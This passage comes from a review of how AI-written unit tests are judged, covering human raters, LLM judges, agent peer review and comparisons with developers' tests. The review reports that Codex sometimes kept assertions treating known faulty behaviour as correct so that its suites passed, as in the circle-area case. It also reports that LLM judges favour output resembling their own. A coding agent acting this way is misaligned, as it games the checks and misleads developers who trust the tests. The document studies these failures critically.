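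The third explanation for the puzzle, that expert reviewers are unreliable, is therefore partly right. One reviewer's low score is poor evidence of a test suite's quality, but a list of duplicated tests or wrong expected values is good evidence regardless of which reviewer wrote it.

### Biases and what to do about them

A rater's impression of one quality can affect the scores for others, which is called a halo effect. Practitioners' comments in the study by Yang and colleagues suggest that correctness scores often depended on how easy the steps were to read. Boorlagadda and Atluri had their expert score six dimensions separately, but each of the four skeletons got the same score for clarity as for maintainability. This may be a halo effect, or it may reflect a real link, since clear code is easier to maintain.

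Separate scores are still worth collecting because they let readers of a study see such patterns. A reviewer can reduce the effect by scoring every suite for correctness before scoring any for clarity. Researchers can also compare the correctness scores with the results of running the tests. If tidy tests with wrong expected values get high marks for correctness, the raters are responding to the layout.

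Chowdhury and colleagues attribute some of the low agreement in their study to raters' different personal standards. The usual remedy is an anchored scale, which describes what each score means. The rubric from Yuan and colleagues does this well for assertions, since two people can check whether an expected value is wrong. Anchors such as "very hard to follow" are more open to interpretation. Even good anchors won't settle a disagreement over whether `fee(3, False) == 5` needs a named constant, so a team should agree on its conventions before rating.

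Reviewers who know that an AI tool wrote a test may look harder for faults if they distrust such tools, or overlook faults if they built the tool. Blinding, which means hiding the source, protects against both, and most of these researchers used it, though Barradas and colleagues did not. Blinding can fail if a test's style reveals its source. In the comparison on 29 historical Python bugs, most of the model's tests had written descriptions that would have given them away. Researchers can remove comments and standardise the formatting first, but then raters are no longer judging the tests as a developer would receive them. Asking raters to guess the source afterwards would show whether the blinding had worked.

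*Small panels.* The panels in these studies had between one and ten people. Averaging several raters cancels out some of their individual quirks, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much. If r is the reliability of a single rater, roughly the correlation between two raters' scores, the reliability of the average of k raters is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If a single rater's reliability is 0.2, that rater's scores are mostly noise. Averaging the scores of six such raters raises the reliability to 0.6, and reaching 0.8 takes 16 raters. With a single-rater reliability of 0.5, four raters are enough to reach 0.8. Improving the rating anchors and training can therefore take less time than adding raters. These figures assume that the raters' errors are unrelated, which is doubtful if they had similar training.

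Raters also have limited time. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, five raters each had two weeks to score 496 tests on four criteria, for $250, or about 50 cents a test. The researchers set the payment and deadline to discourage careless answers, but raters are still likely to read later tests less closely than earlier ones. Researchers can check for this by including a few tests that the rater has already scored.

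Experts can miss errors when they rate tests without running them. Schlötermann and Crea gave a score of 4 out of 5 to tests that could not run because of their imports. Such errors are hard to spot by reading the code, but a test runner finds them in seconds. Mouman built a plug-in that shows developers smell warnings, short error messages and coverage next to each generated test. Nine developers who tried it said this information helped them, but they wanted improvements before fully trusting generated tests. *Tracking the Moving Target* (2025) also recommends combining measurements with expert assessment when evaluating models in industry.

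Running the tests first would not catch a test that records a bug as correct behaviour, like the one for `StringUtils.equals`, because such a test still passes. The raters in the SPARC study saw the C function and the two tests, and had to work out the intended behaviour from the function. If the function had contained a bug, a careful rater might have given full marks for correctness to the test that confirmed it, which is the same mistake the models make. Yang and colleagues avoided this by briefing their practitioners on the requirements before the rating began.

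## Language models as stand-in reviewers

Expert review is too slow for the number of tests that models write, so many evaluators use a language model, called an LLM judge, as the reviewer. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) identifies 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering. The judges assessed generated code in 27 of these studies and tests in only three, so much of the evidence on LLM judges comes from ordinary code.

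### How a judge scores a suite

He and colleagues describe a judge as a function that takes the material to judge, the criteria, the type of evaluation (scoring one item, comparing two or ranking several) and sometimes a reference, such as a solution known to be correct. It returns a verdict, often with an explanation and suggestions.

To judge the agent's two tests for `Parcel`, an evaluator would put the class, the tests and a rubric into one prompt and ask for a score and a reason on each dimension. A good judge would give a low score for assertion strength. If the prompt also contained the courier's price list, the judge could check whether an expected price was right. Without the list, it has only the code, so it can mistake a bug for correct behavior, as a model does when it copies a bug into its assertion.

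Evaluators then compare the judge's verdicts with those of people. For yes/no verdicts, the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which the two agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a judge and an engineer each accept 80 of 100 tests and give the same verdict on 72. Chance alone would produce agreement on 68% of the tests (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so κ is 0.04/0.32, or about 0.13. Agreement of 72% sounds respectable, but here it is barely better than chance.

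A judge's agreement with people also depends on how well people agree with each other. If a single rater has a reliability of 0.2, even a judge that perfectly reproduced the average opinion of unlimited raters would correlate with that rater at only about 0.45 (the square root of 0.2). *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) therefore compares judges with a human baseline, separately for items on which people mostly agree and items on which they don't.

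### Agents that review one another

Tabassum and colleagues built VibeCheck entirely on model reviewers. Four agents wrote tests for 15 student projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Three were AI code editors (Kiro, Antigravity and Cursor), and the fourth was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own. Each agent's suite then went to the other three for review. The reviewers saw key parts of the project and the test files, scored five dimensions from 0 to 5, listed specific problems and stated how confident they were.

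These are the average scores per test file:

| Tests written by | Runnability | Assertion strength | Logic and edge cases | Isolation | Maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | 4.41 | 4.37 | 4.52 | 2.78 | 0.83 |
| Antigravity | 3.80 | 3.63 | 3.82 | 2.95 | 1.37 |
| Cursor | 3.45 | 3.50 | 3.66 | 2.39 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 3.38 | 3.36 | 3.44 | 2.64 | 1.71 |

The reviewers' lists of problems give the following shares of test files:

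| Tests written by | Blocking error | Weak assertion | Missing case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | 36.0% | 62.4% | 82.9% |
| Antigravity | 75.5% | 92.3% | 99.4% |
| Cursor | 45.1% | 93.1% | 98.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 52.3% | 81.8% | 99.2% |

Reviewers listed about two to three times as many weak assertions as blocking errors (errors that stop tests from running). Tabassum and colleagues conclude that generated tests often run but check too little.

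One of their examples has a flaw that is easy to miss. Here is the same flaw in a test for `Parcel`:

```
def test_fee_rejects_zero_weight():
    try:
        Parcel().fee(0, False)
    except ValueError as error:
        assert "positive" in str(error)
```

The test's only assertion runs after an error, so if somebody deleted the check for zero weight, `fee` would return 5, no assertion would run and the test would pass. A model reviewer that points this out is useful because a developer can confirm the flaw in seconds.

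The scores are harder to trust than the individual findings. The reviewers' lists of problems show a gap between how well the tests run and how well they check the code, but the rubric scores for runnability and assertion strength are almost equal for every agent. Reviewers also gave Kiro 4.52 out of 5 for logic and edge cases while reporting missing cases in 83% of its files. A reviewer can nearly always think of another case to test, so a warning that applies to 99% of files doesn't help much in judging any one of them.

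Kiro's isolation scores are odd too. Scores from 0 to 5 with an average of 2.78 can have a standard deviation of at most 2.48, and only if every score is 0 or 5. Kiro's was 2.37, so most files must have scored close to 0 or 5. Reviewers may have treated isolation as all or nothing, or missing scores may have entered the average as zeros. Kiro also had the lowest maintainability score of the four, yet the highest overall score on 10 of the 15 projects.

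Although each agent ran its tests as it wrote them, reviewers still reported blocking errors in between a third and three quarters of the files. Running the tests would have shown whether many were broken or the reviewers were often wrong, but the paper gives no pass rates.

Tabassum and colleagues prepared a check that doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinions. Before looking at any generated tests, they listed the behaviours that each project's tests should cover, including business rules, invalid input and error handling. A suite gets credit for a behaviour only if a test checks it with a meaningful assertion. But they don't report what share of these behaviours each suite covered, so readers can't compare it with the reviewers' scores.

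The reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to quality. It correlated with the overall score at only 0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.44), so the true correlation could be zero. The overall score also came from the same reviewers, so the correlation shows only whether confident reviewers gave higher scores, and an evaluator needs to know whether they were right more often.

### When the reviewers share a model

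All three code editors in VibeCheck also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. No agent reviewed its own tests, but the same model wrote and reviewed every test. If that model tends to overlook null inputs, it will omit them when it writes tests and may not flag their absence when it reviews them. Tabassum and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between their reviewers is not independent confirmation, and no person checked the scores.

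Reviewers that use different models can share mistakes as well. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges labelled 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding judges with the same φ could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Three reviewers built on one model probably have a higher φ. If it were 0.7, they would be worth 1.25 votes.

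Judges can also favour work that resembles their own. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models whether Java and Python functions were correct and compared the answers with test results. Some functions came from the same eight models and others from human developers. For each judge, they subtracted the share of functions that passed their tests from the share the judge accepted. For Java, GPT-4-turbo's result was +0.41 on its own code, between +0.19 and +0.35 on code by the other models, and −0.47 on human code.

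The comparison exaggerates the apparently large bias against human authors. Crupi and colleagues had removed the problems for which the human solution failed, so all the human functions had passed their tests and any mistake about them lowered the figure. Most of the generated code had failed its tests, so mistakes about it mostly raised the figure. A judge that guessed at random would also seem to favour models.

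A fairer comparison uses only correct code. GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of all correct Java methods but only 53% of the correct human-written ones, so some preference for model-written code remains. Part of this gap may come from difficulty, since models mostly solve the easier problems and their correct solutions may be easier to judge.

Later evidence suggests that judges respond more to style than to authorship. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek chose Haiku's solutions over DeepSeek's 63% to 64% of the time. When only one of two solutions had a written description, Haiku chose the documented one 84% of the time. The preference disappeared when the researchers standardised the code's surface features.

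Standardising the code before review, as with human raters, therefore reduces this bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that same-family preference can remain even when no judge scores its own output, so choosing a judge from a different company also helps.

### Do the tests cover the requirements?

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation*, Huang, Chew and colleagues (2025) compared language-model judges with experts on the narrower question of how completely tests cover a feature's description. Experienced product owners wrote 100 feature descriptions for a billing system, each listing what the feature must do. GPT-4.1 then wrote acceptance tests for them, using steps in structured English that describe a situation, an action and the expected result. Three senior test engineers with at least eight years' experience scored each set's coverage from 0 to 100.

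The engineers and the judges used the same rubric. Scenario completeness counted for 40% of the score, agreement with the stated requirements for 30%, concerns specific to the type of web request for 20%, and the quality of the assertions for 10%. The researchers ran 20 model configurations five times each.

| Judge | Average error (points) | Cost per 1,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.07 | $1.01 |
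| GPT-5, most reasoning | 6.16 | $78.96 |
| GPT-5, least reasoning | 7.69 | $23.57 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, least reasoning | 16.83 | $0.45 |

GPT-4o Mini matched the engineers' score exactly for 32.6% of the scripts and came within five points for 56.8%. Each evaluation cost about a tenth of a cent. The developers who rated ChatGPT's tests earned roughly 500 times that per test, although the tasks were different.

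An average error of six points is good only if the engineers' scores varied widely. If the scores were spread evenly between 80 and 100, a judge that always answered 90 would have an average error of five. Huang and colleagues report neither the spread of the scores nor how closely the three engineers agreed. Their results show that a cheap model can apply a detailed rubric about as well as an expensive one, at least when the requirements are in the prompt. Assertions made up only a tenth of the score, so the results don't show that judges can assess them.

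### Correctness and code quality

Language model judges do much worse on code quality than on correctness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, using 1,962 programs scored by how much work they need before release. A program scores 5 if it needs none, 4 if it works but needs minor tidying, 3 if it works but needs major tidying, 2 if it needs a small repair, 1 if it needs a large repair, and 0 if rewriting it would be easier.

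To get programs at every level, the researchers had a model damage good ones in set ways. For example, replacing descriptive names with single letters can lower a program's score to 4, and an off-by-one error can lower it to 2. Tests confirmed which programs still worked. An expert then checked every score, and two others who scored a tenth of the programs agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.967). The anchored scale probably explains why agreement was so much higher than in most studies of expert ratings.

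The researchers measured the judges with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). For a yes/no question,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and TN are the numbers of correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for guessing and −1 for a judge that is always wrong. Suppose 100 programs are tidy and 100 are not, and a judge gets 55 of each group right. Its MCC is (55 × 55 − 45 × 45) / 10,000 = 0.10, or 10%. MCC is stricter than accuracy when one answer is much more common. If 90 of 100 programs are good, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate, but its MCC counts as zero.

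The last column below gives the accuracy each MCC would correspond to if the two groups were the same size and the judge made equally many mistakes on each.

| Question for the judge | MCC | Right answers in a balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Is the program beyond repair? | above 75% in most cases | above 87% |
| Does the program do what it should? | 35–40% with a simple prompt | 68–70% |
| Does a working program need tidying? | 5–15% | 53–58% |
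| Does the program need restructuring, or only a small change? | below 10% | below 55% |

Judges were only moderately good at assessing correctness and barely better than chance at assessing code quality. Letting the judge run the program and use other tools raised the Matthews correlation coefficient for correctness by about a fifth, for example from 40% to 48%. He et al. describe a similar improvement, with a tool for running code raising a judge's agreement with the ground truth from below 42% to about 72%.

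Simple metrics of textual similarity to a reference solution did better on code quality, with an MCC of 25% to 33%. This result probably overstates how well they work. The researchers made the untidy programs by editing good ones, so lower similarity to the reference often meant the code had been damaged. In ordinary development there is no reference test suite to compare with.

The judges were also too harsh. On programs that were not beyond repair, the average true score was 2.94, while the judges' averages ranged from 1.39 to 2.36. They were better at ranking programs, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.49 with the true scores. GPT-4-turbo was too lenient in the study by Crupi and colleagues, where it accepted half of the incorrect Java methods. An evaluator who accepts every suite with a score of at least 3 could therefore reject most good work with one judge and accept a lot of bad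 work with another.

Some results are more favourable. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the best judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.81 for code translated between programming languages and 0.69 for code written from a description, though a simple measure of text similarity did almost as well on the second task, at 0.65. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), which evaluates whole projects by coding agents, a judge agreed with people 85% of the time on whether a submission broke an explicit rule (κ = 0.71). Its scores for qualities such as readability and organisation also correlated strongly with human averages.

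The *ProjDevBench* result shows that judges can assess quality to some extent, but correlations are easier to achieve when the work ranges from very bad to very good. The judges with an MCC of 5% to 15% had to distinguish polished programs from working ones with modest flaws, which is closer to the choice a team faces when every generated suite runs and has high coverage.

### Judges of test code

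*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) showed language-model judges two answers to the same task, one known to be right, and asked for the better one. On tasks that involved writing unit tests, a judge based on a GPT model chose correctly 77.5% of the time when the prompt had no misleading cues. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt lowered its accuracy to 62.5%. Guessing would give 50%.

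Other cues, such as describing one answer as an improved version, raised judges' accuracy when they favoured the right answer and lowered it when they favoured the wrong one. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard recommend testing for such effects and swapping the order of the two answers. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that judges often change their choice when the order is reversed.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to answer specific yes/no checks instead of giving a general opinion. The benchmark has 90 tasks in which an agent writes tests for a real open-source project. Professional engineers write about 17 checks for each task, and three experts audit them independently. The checks cover whether the tests address all the gaps, are in the right place, follow the project's conventions and reuse its helper functions. Only the checks on gaps count towards the final result.

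The benchmark also runs the tests on working code, where they must pass, and on a version of that code that does nothing, where they must fail. This catches tests that check nothing, but it is much weaker than ordinary mutation testing. The agent's two `is not None` tests for `Parcel` would get through, because a Python method that does nothing returns `None` and so fails them.

The eight models in the comparison passed this run more often than they passed the required checks, by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. Missing edge cases explained much of the gap. Models usually followed project-wide conventions but often failed to reuse helper functions from the part of the code they were testing.

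### What a model reviewer can take over

Model reviewers are most reliable when the question is specific and the answer is in the material they are given. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a judge gave the same answer as people on 96.9% of 732 checklist items, though the items concerned agents' work on tasks other than writing tests, and the figure isn't adjusted for chance agreement. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a judge agreed closely with people on whether an explanation of a program failure identified the cause and suggested a remedy. It agreed less on whether the explanation was brief enough, and was more lenient than people were.

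A language model can find many of the missing cases, provided somebody has written down what the code should do. It can also look for weak assertions and check concrete conventions, such as whether a test uses an existing helper function, but it isn't needed to check whether tests run. Experts would still write a checklist and review a sample of the model's answers, but they would not have to read every test.

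Checking a test's expected values is harder. The best language models are right perhaps two thirds of the time about whether ordinary code is correct, and nobody has shown that they do better on assertions. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) shows why human reviewers are not a safe fallback. A written specification that gives the expected result would help both models and people.

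People still need to review structure and maintainability. The evidence that model judges can score these qualities is mixed, and the least favourable results come from comparing similar programs, which matters most here. Even *Trace2Eval* (2026), in which a judge sometimes matched human reviewers better than the reviewers matched each other, keeps human review for quality that depends on context. The judge's prompt also rarely includes who will maintain the tests or how the code is likely to change.

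## Agent-written tests in real projects

Researchers usually discard the tests they generate for an experiment. In a working project, an agent's tests supplement or replace the developers' own, and someone has to decide whether to keep them. Researchers can therefore compare the agent's tests with the developers' and see which ones engineers accepted.

### Agents against the projects' own tests

*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 240 open-source projects, 80 each in Python, C++ and Rust. The projects had up to 10,000 lines of code and came with human-written tests that all passed. The researchers deleted those tests and asked Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, Cursor running Grok 4.6, and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol to write new ones. They told the agents to write a suite that a maintainer would accept,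 including error paths and edge cases, and not to change the program. The agents could run their tests but had no internet access. The researchers also renamed identifiers to make it harder for a model to recall the original tests from its training data.

These are the averages per project:

| | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 92.6% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 76.2% |
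| Mutation score | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |
| Listed edge cases tested | 88.5% | 84.1% | 71.8% | 46.1% |
| Tests that still pass when the code does nothing | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |
| Lines of test code | 2,277 | 1,575 | 536 | 1,485 |
| Line coverage, large projects | 90.5% | 87.5% | 75.5% | 73.0% |
| Mutation score, large projects | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |

A separate model, Kimi K3, wrote the list of edge cases after reading each project's public functions. The list may therefore overrepresent cases that language models tend to produce, and developers may have chosen not to test some of them. For the fourth row, the researchers replaced every function body with one that does nothing. About one in seven of Claude Code's tests still passed, so those tests checked nothing useful.

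All three agents' tests had higher coverage and mutation scores than the developers' tests. Pasternak and colleagues attribute much of the lead to the number of tests. That explanation fits Claude Code, which typically wrote more than seven times as many tests as the developers had. Its tests covered an average of 2.2 lines of the program each, compared with 8.5 for the developers' tests. But it doesn't fit Codex. On projects of up to 1,000 lines, Codex wrote 32 tests on average and the developers 37, yet Codex's tests killed 84% of the mutants and the developers' killed 67%.

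The lead shrinks as projects grow. On projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex's tests ran slightly more of the code than the developers' tests but killed slightly fewer mutants. A coverage report would show only the first difference, which favours Codex.

The developers' tests are also a modest standard, since they left almost a quarter of the lines untested and more than a third of the mutants undetected. The developers presumably wrote them for their own purposes and in limited time, while the agents were told to cover everything and had no limit on how much text they could process. Pasternak and colleagues note that large companies often have more mature test suites, which could narrow the gap.

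Test suites with high scores still contained wrong expected values. The researchers ran Codex three times on each of 225 projects and examined its reasoning and commands. In 75 of the 675 runs (11.1%), the finished suite kept an assertion that treated faulty behaviour as correct or had become too weak to check the intended property. In a geometry library called geometer, Codex found that the program calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr², then wrote a test that expects a circle of radius 2 to have an area of 8π, twice the correct value. That assertion raises both scores, but a reviewer who remembered the formula would reject it.

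The prompt was partly responsible, because it required all tests to pass and banned changes to the program. Codex could not fix the formula or leave a failing test to expose the error, although it could have left the assertion out.

Codex never tried to measure coverage in 376 of the runs (55.7%), so a coverage target cannot explain all of its high figures. The researchers then gave it a stricter prompt on 41 projects, with instructions to read all the source files, work out expected results from the intended behaviour, and check coverage once the tests passed. Line coverage rose from 92.2% to 96.4% and the mutation score from 70.0% to 73.6%. The paper doesn't report whether wrong expected values became rarer, which is the change an expert reviewer would care about most.

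### Claude's tests against Django's and Pandas's

Leith compared individual tests rather than suites, using tests that an agent had written during ordinary development. The agent's tests come from Extractor, a tool for analysing compiled Apple software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the whole program over several weeks, including 1,423 tests. In 78% of the episodes in which Claude wrote or edited tests, nobody had asked for any. The human tests come from two large Python projects, the web framework Django and the data analysis library Pandas.

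Leith first undid the code change that accompanied each test to see whether the test would fail. He also planted small faults, in the code from that change and then in all the code the test was likely to run. Finally, AI agents scored the design of each test on seven qualities, and a person confirmed every flaw the agents called critical.

| | Extractor (Claude) | Django | Pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
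| Tests that fail when the code change is undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Planted faults caught, code from the same change | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Planted faults caught, code the test runs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical design flaw | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Tests with a moderate design flaw | 19.4% | 12.9% | 14.8% |

Claude's tests caught faults about as well as the human ones. The first row is the least demanding check, because if a change adds a function, undoing the change removes it, and any test that calls the function will fail however weak its assertions are.

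The study's title says that Claude's tests are "not weaker", which is a statistical claim about how much worse they could be without contradicting the data. For critical flaws, the limit is 3.2 percentage points above Pandas's rate. That rate is only 0.3%, so critical flaws could be ten times as common in Claude's tests and the claim would still hold. The observed rates are based on six flawed tests in Extractor and one in Pandas, too few to settle whether Claude's tests are weaker. Moderate flaws were more common in Claude's tests than in either human project, but nobody checked those flaws by hand.

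One critical flaw is in Claude's test of a function that looks up a program file by name. The function should prefer an exact match to a partial one, and the test's description states that it checks this. But the test sets up only one file, so a partial match finds the same file as an exact match. When Leith's team deleted the code for exact matches, the test still passed. A reviewer who trusted the description would have approved the test.

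The rubric results are mixed on the qualities that experts criticise. The AI reviewers flagged weak or loose assertions in 14% of Claude's tests, 11% of Django's and 9% of Pandas's. Claude's tests did better on structure, with only one of 298 combining unrelated checks, compared with 8 of 342 for Django and 21 of 344 for Pandas. The reviewers also made far fewer remarks about unclear purpose in Claude's tests, although model judges tend to favour documented code, and a clear description is easy for a model to write.

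Test quality varies with the model version. Leith applied the same rubric to Quay, a system Red Hat maintains for storing software packages. Of the tests that Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier Claude models wrote, 10.3% had a critical flaw, compared with 3.7% for later Claude models. Poor ratings of tests from 2023 or 2024 may therefore understate the quality of current ones. Claude wrote every generated test in the study in Python, so it is unknown how far the result extends to other languages and other companies' models.

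The two comparisons weaken the claim that generated tests catch fewer faults than developers' tests when the program is correct and the tests are meant to catch later mistakes. They do much less to address complaints about maintainability. No engineer rated or maintained the tests in either study, and Claude Code outperformed the developers with about 50% more test code than they had written. A suite that beats a project's existing tests may also still deserve a poor rating, because the existing tests may be poor too.

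### Tests in public repositories

Studies of public code show what agents contribute to real projects, but researchers have to infer who wrote each test. In *Testing with AI Agents* (2026), Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues studied ten TypeScript projects. They traced the author of every line and counted a test as an agent's only if an agent had written all of it. By this strict rule, agents made 366 of the 2,232 commits that added tests, or 16.4%.

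Agents' tests had a median of 12 lines and two assertions, compared with 11 lines and one assertion for developers' tests. The agents' tests also had slightly simpler logic, with an average cyclomatic complexity of 1.09 compared with 1.31. In the class-level Python experiment, by contrast, models wrote more complicated tests than people did. The agents in the TypeScript projects could see existing tests, and copying their style may have kept the new ones simple. Yoshimoto and colleagues worry that the extra assertions cause assertion roulette, although Veloso and Hora found more assertions in the best tests than in the worst.

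The authorship rule affects these results because an agent's test moves to the human group if a developer corrects even one line of it. The agents' group therefore contains only tests that nobody has changed, either because they were good or because nobody looked at them closely. In one of the ten projects, agents made all 26 commits that added tests, but developers had removed or modified those tests by the latest release. The researchers had to leave that project out of the comparison, so the averages don't include the tests that developers rejected.

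Coverage could be measured in only three projects, with 59 commits by agents. On average, the agents' commits changed statement coverage by between 0 and +0.07 percentage points, and the developers' commits changed it by between −0.09 and 0. These differences are too small to show that either group tests better.

*Beyond Test Presence* covers far more code, with 204,673 test files, and uses a looser rule. A file belongs to the agents if an agent opened the pull request that changed it. (A pull request is a proposed change that other people can review before it joins the project.) Developers may have edited the file before accepting it. A program then read the Python files without running them:

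| | Developers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Strong assertions, such as a comparison with an exact value | 88.1% | 85.4% |
| Assertions the program could not classify | 1.46% | 11.58% |
| Kinds of edge case per file | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Patterns linked to flaky tests per file | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The program was built for methods with names such as `assertEquals` and classifies a plain `assert` statement as "unknown". Plain `assert` is the normal style in pytest, a popular Python test framework, and every `Parcel` test uses it, so the 11.58% may mostly show that agents tend to use pytest. The researchers instead suggest that agents often misspell or invent assertion methods, which would also explain the unclassified assertions. They acknowledge that the program's difficulty with pytest rules out a direct comparison.

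The other two rows have a similar problem. The program found assertions in only 7% of the developers' files and 16% of the agents' files, so it probably missed many tests or read files that weren't tests. Edge cases and risky patterns are both counted per file, so a group with more recognisable test code will score higher on both. This could explain both the agents' apparent strength in edge cases and their apparent weakness in stability.

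The program also reported that neither group ever tested a negative number, which the researchers call a blind spot. This result is a measurement error. The program searches for the constant −1, but Python's parser represents −1 as a minus sign applied to the constant 1, so the search never finds a match. Models did sometimes use negative numbers in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

To assess flakiness, the program counted patterns such as fixed pauses, random numbers and opening files, though a test that opens a file is not necessarily flaky. The researchers planned to run a sample of the tests 100 times each but report no results. The figures of 0.41 and 0.30 therefore suggest where to look for flaky tests but don't measure how many there are.

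### Why the projects matter

Agents don't work equally in all projects, which can distort any comparison that mixes projects together. Suppose developers and agents each make 100 pull requests across two projects:

| | Developers' pull requests with tests | Agents' pull requests with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Project A, which tests carefully | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Project B, which rarely tests | 2 of 10 (20%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
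| Both together | 74 of 100 (74%) | 36 of 100 (36%) |

Agents add tests more often in each project, but they seem to add them half as often overall because most of their work is in the project where tests are rarely added.

*Testing with Coding Agents* compares pull requests within each of 391 Java projects. It covers 114,134 merged pull requests, 18,375 of which show traces of an agent, such as a co-author line. Across all projects combined, 60.1% of pull requests with agent traces changed test code, compared with 59.4% of the others. Within a project, and for changes of the same size, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times as high with an agent. If 60% of developers' pull requests in a project changed tests, that would correspond to about 71% for agents.

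Pull requests with an agent were also more likely to add tests but less likely to modify or delete them. Both tendencies make a test suite grow and leave more of its upkeep to developers. The paper also cites a benchmark in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but did not check the new behaviour. Coverage would not reveal such outdated tests, because they still run the code.

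The two groups differed less in quality. In the 95 projects that the researchers could build, both groups covered their changes to the program about equally well. Differences in test smells were borderline and disappeared when the researchers compared individual tests. Some developers probably used agents without leaving a trace, which would make the groups look more alike than they are.

Whether a pull request was accepted is weak evidence of how good its tests are. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026) found in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* that agents' pull requests with tests were larger and took longer to complete than those without, but that projects merged both at similar rates. Reviewers accept or reject the whole change, so they may merge a useful feature with weak tests.

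### People working with generated tests

Experiments with people can measure effects that neither coverage nor a repository shows. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of help for students writing Java tests. Ten students could use any general AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and most had it write tests. Eight used TestCompass, which finds code that the student's tests have not run and has a model suggest what to test there. Each suggestion names a behaviour, an action and the expected outcome, but the student writes the code.

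The students tested a program that steers a rover on Mars and another that keeps score in bowling:

| | Rover, advice only | Rover, general assistant | Bowling, advice only | Bowling, general assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the tests themselves | 22.3 | 11.1 | 27.1 | 8.9 |
| Number of tests | 12.0 | 28.3 | 17.9 | 27.6 |
| Branch coverage | 72.3% | 87.7% | 80.5% | 86.8% |
| Mutation score | 79.2% | 84.9% | 80.8% | 91.5% |
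| Tests with errors | 0.0% | 0.3% | 11.0% | 2.6% |
| Maintainability warnings per test | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Quality of test names (1–5) | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

Fang and colleagues emphasise that most differences in quality were not statistically significant, and conclude that advice alone can support good testing. But with 18 students, only very large differences could reach significance. Coverage and mutation scores were higher with the general assistant in both tasks, so we can't conclude from this experiment that the two kinds of help are equally good.

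In each task, 87.5% of the students with TestCompass ran their tests or looked at the results, compared with 50% and 60% of those with a general assistant. This is a drawback of generated tests, because students who don't run a test can't notice that it fails. Students rated the general assistant as more helpful than TestCompass (4.7 out of 5, compared with 3.3), but neither group felt they knew more about testing afterwards. The students were novices, and experienced engineers might check generated tests more carefully.

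TestCompass uses coverage to find code that needs attention and then describes the untested behaviour, which is close to how aviation engineers use coverage. But the model is given the program's code when it works out the expected outcome, so its advice could repeat a bug in that code. Both programs in the experiment came with written requirements, which students could use to catch such a mistake.

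An older experiment measured whether readable tests help people do their work. Deljouyi, Koohestani and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhancing the Understandability of Generated Unit Tests*, started from tests generated by EvoSuite, which searches for calls that raise coverage. One of these tests had a name ending in `CallsEquals3` and named a weapon "N&zMn$@6gffi<". The researchers had a small model, Code Llama 7B, replace such data with realistic values, improve the names and add comments. Average instruction coverage hardly changed, at 24.4% with the model's changes and 25.0% without them.

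The researchers then planted four bugs in each of two Java classes and gave 32 students and professional developers 30 minutes per class to fix them. Everyone worked on one class with the original tests and on the other with the improved ones. For a class that calculates calorie budgets, participants fixed a median of four bugs with the improved tests and three with the originals. For a class about weapons in a game, the median was four with either set. Overall, participants fixed significantly more bugs with the improved tests (p = 0.024). The time saved was not quite significant (p = 0.063).

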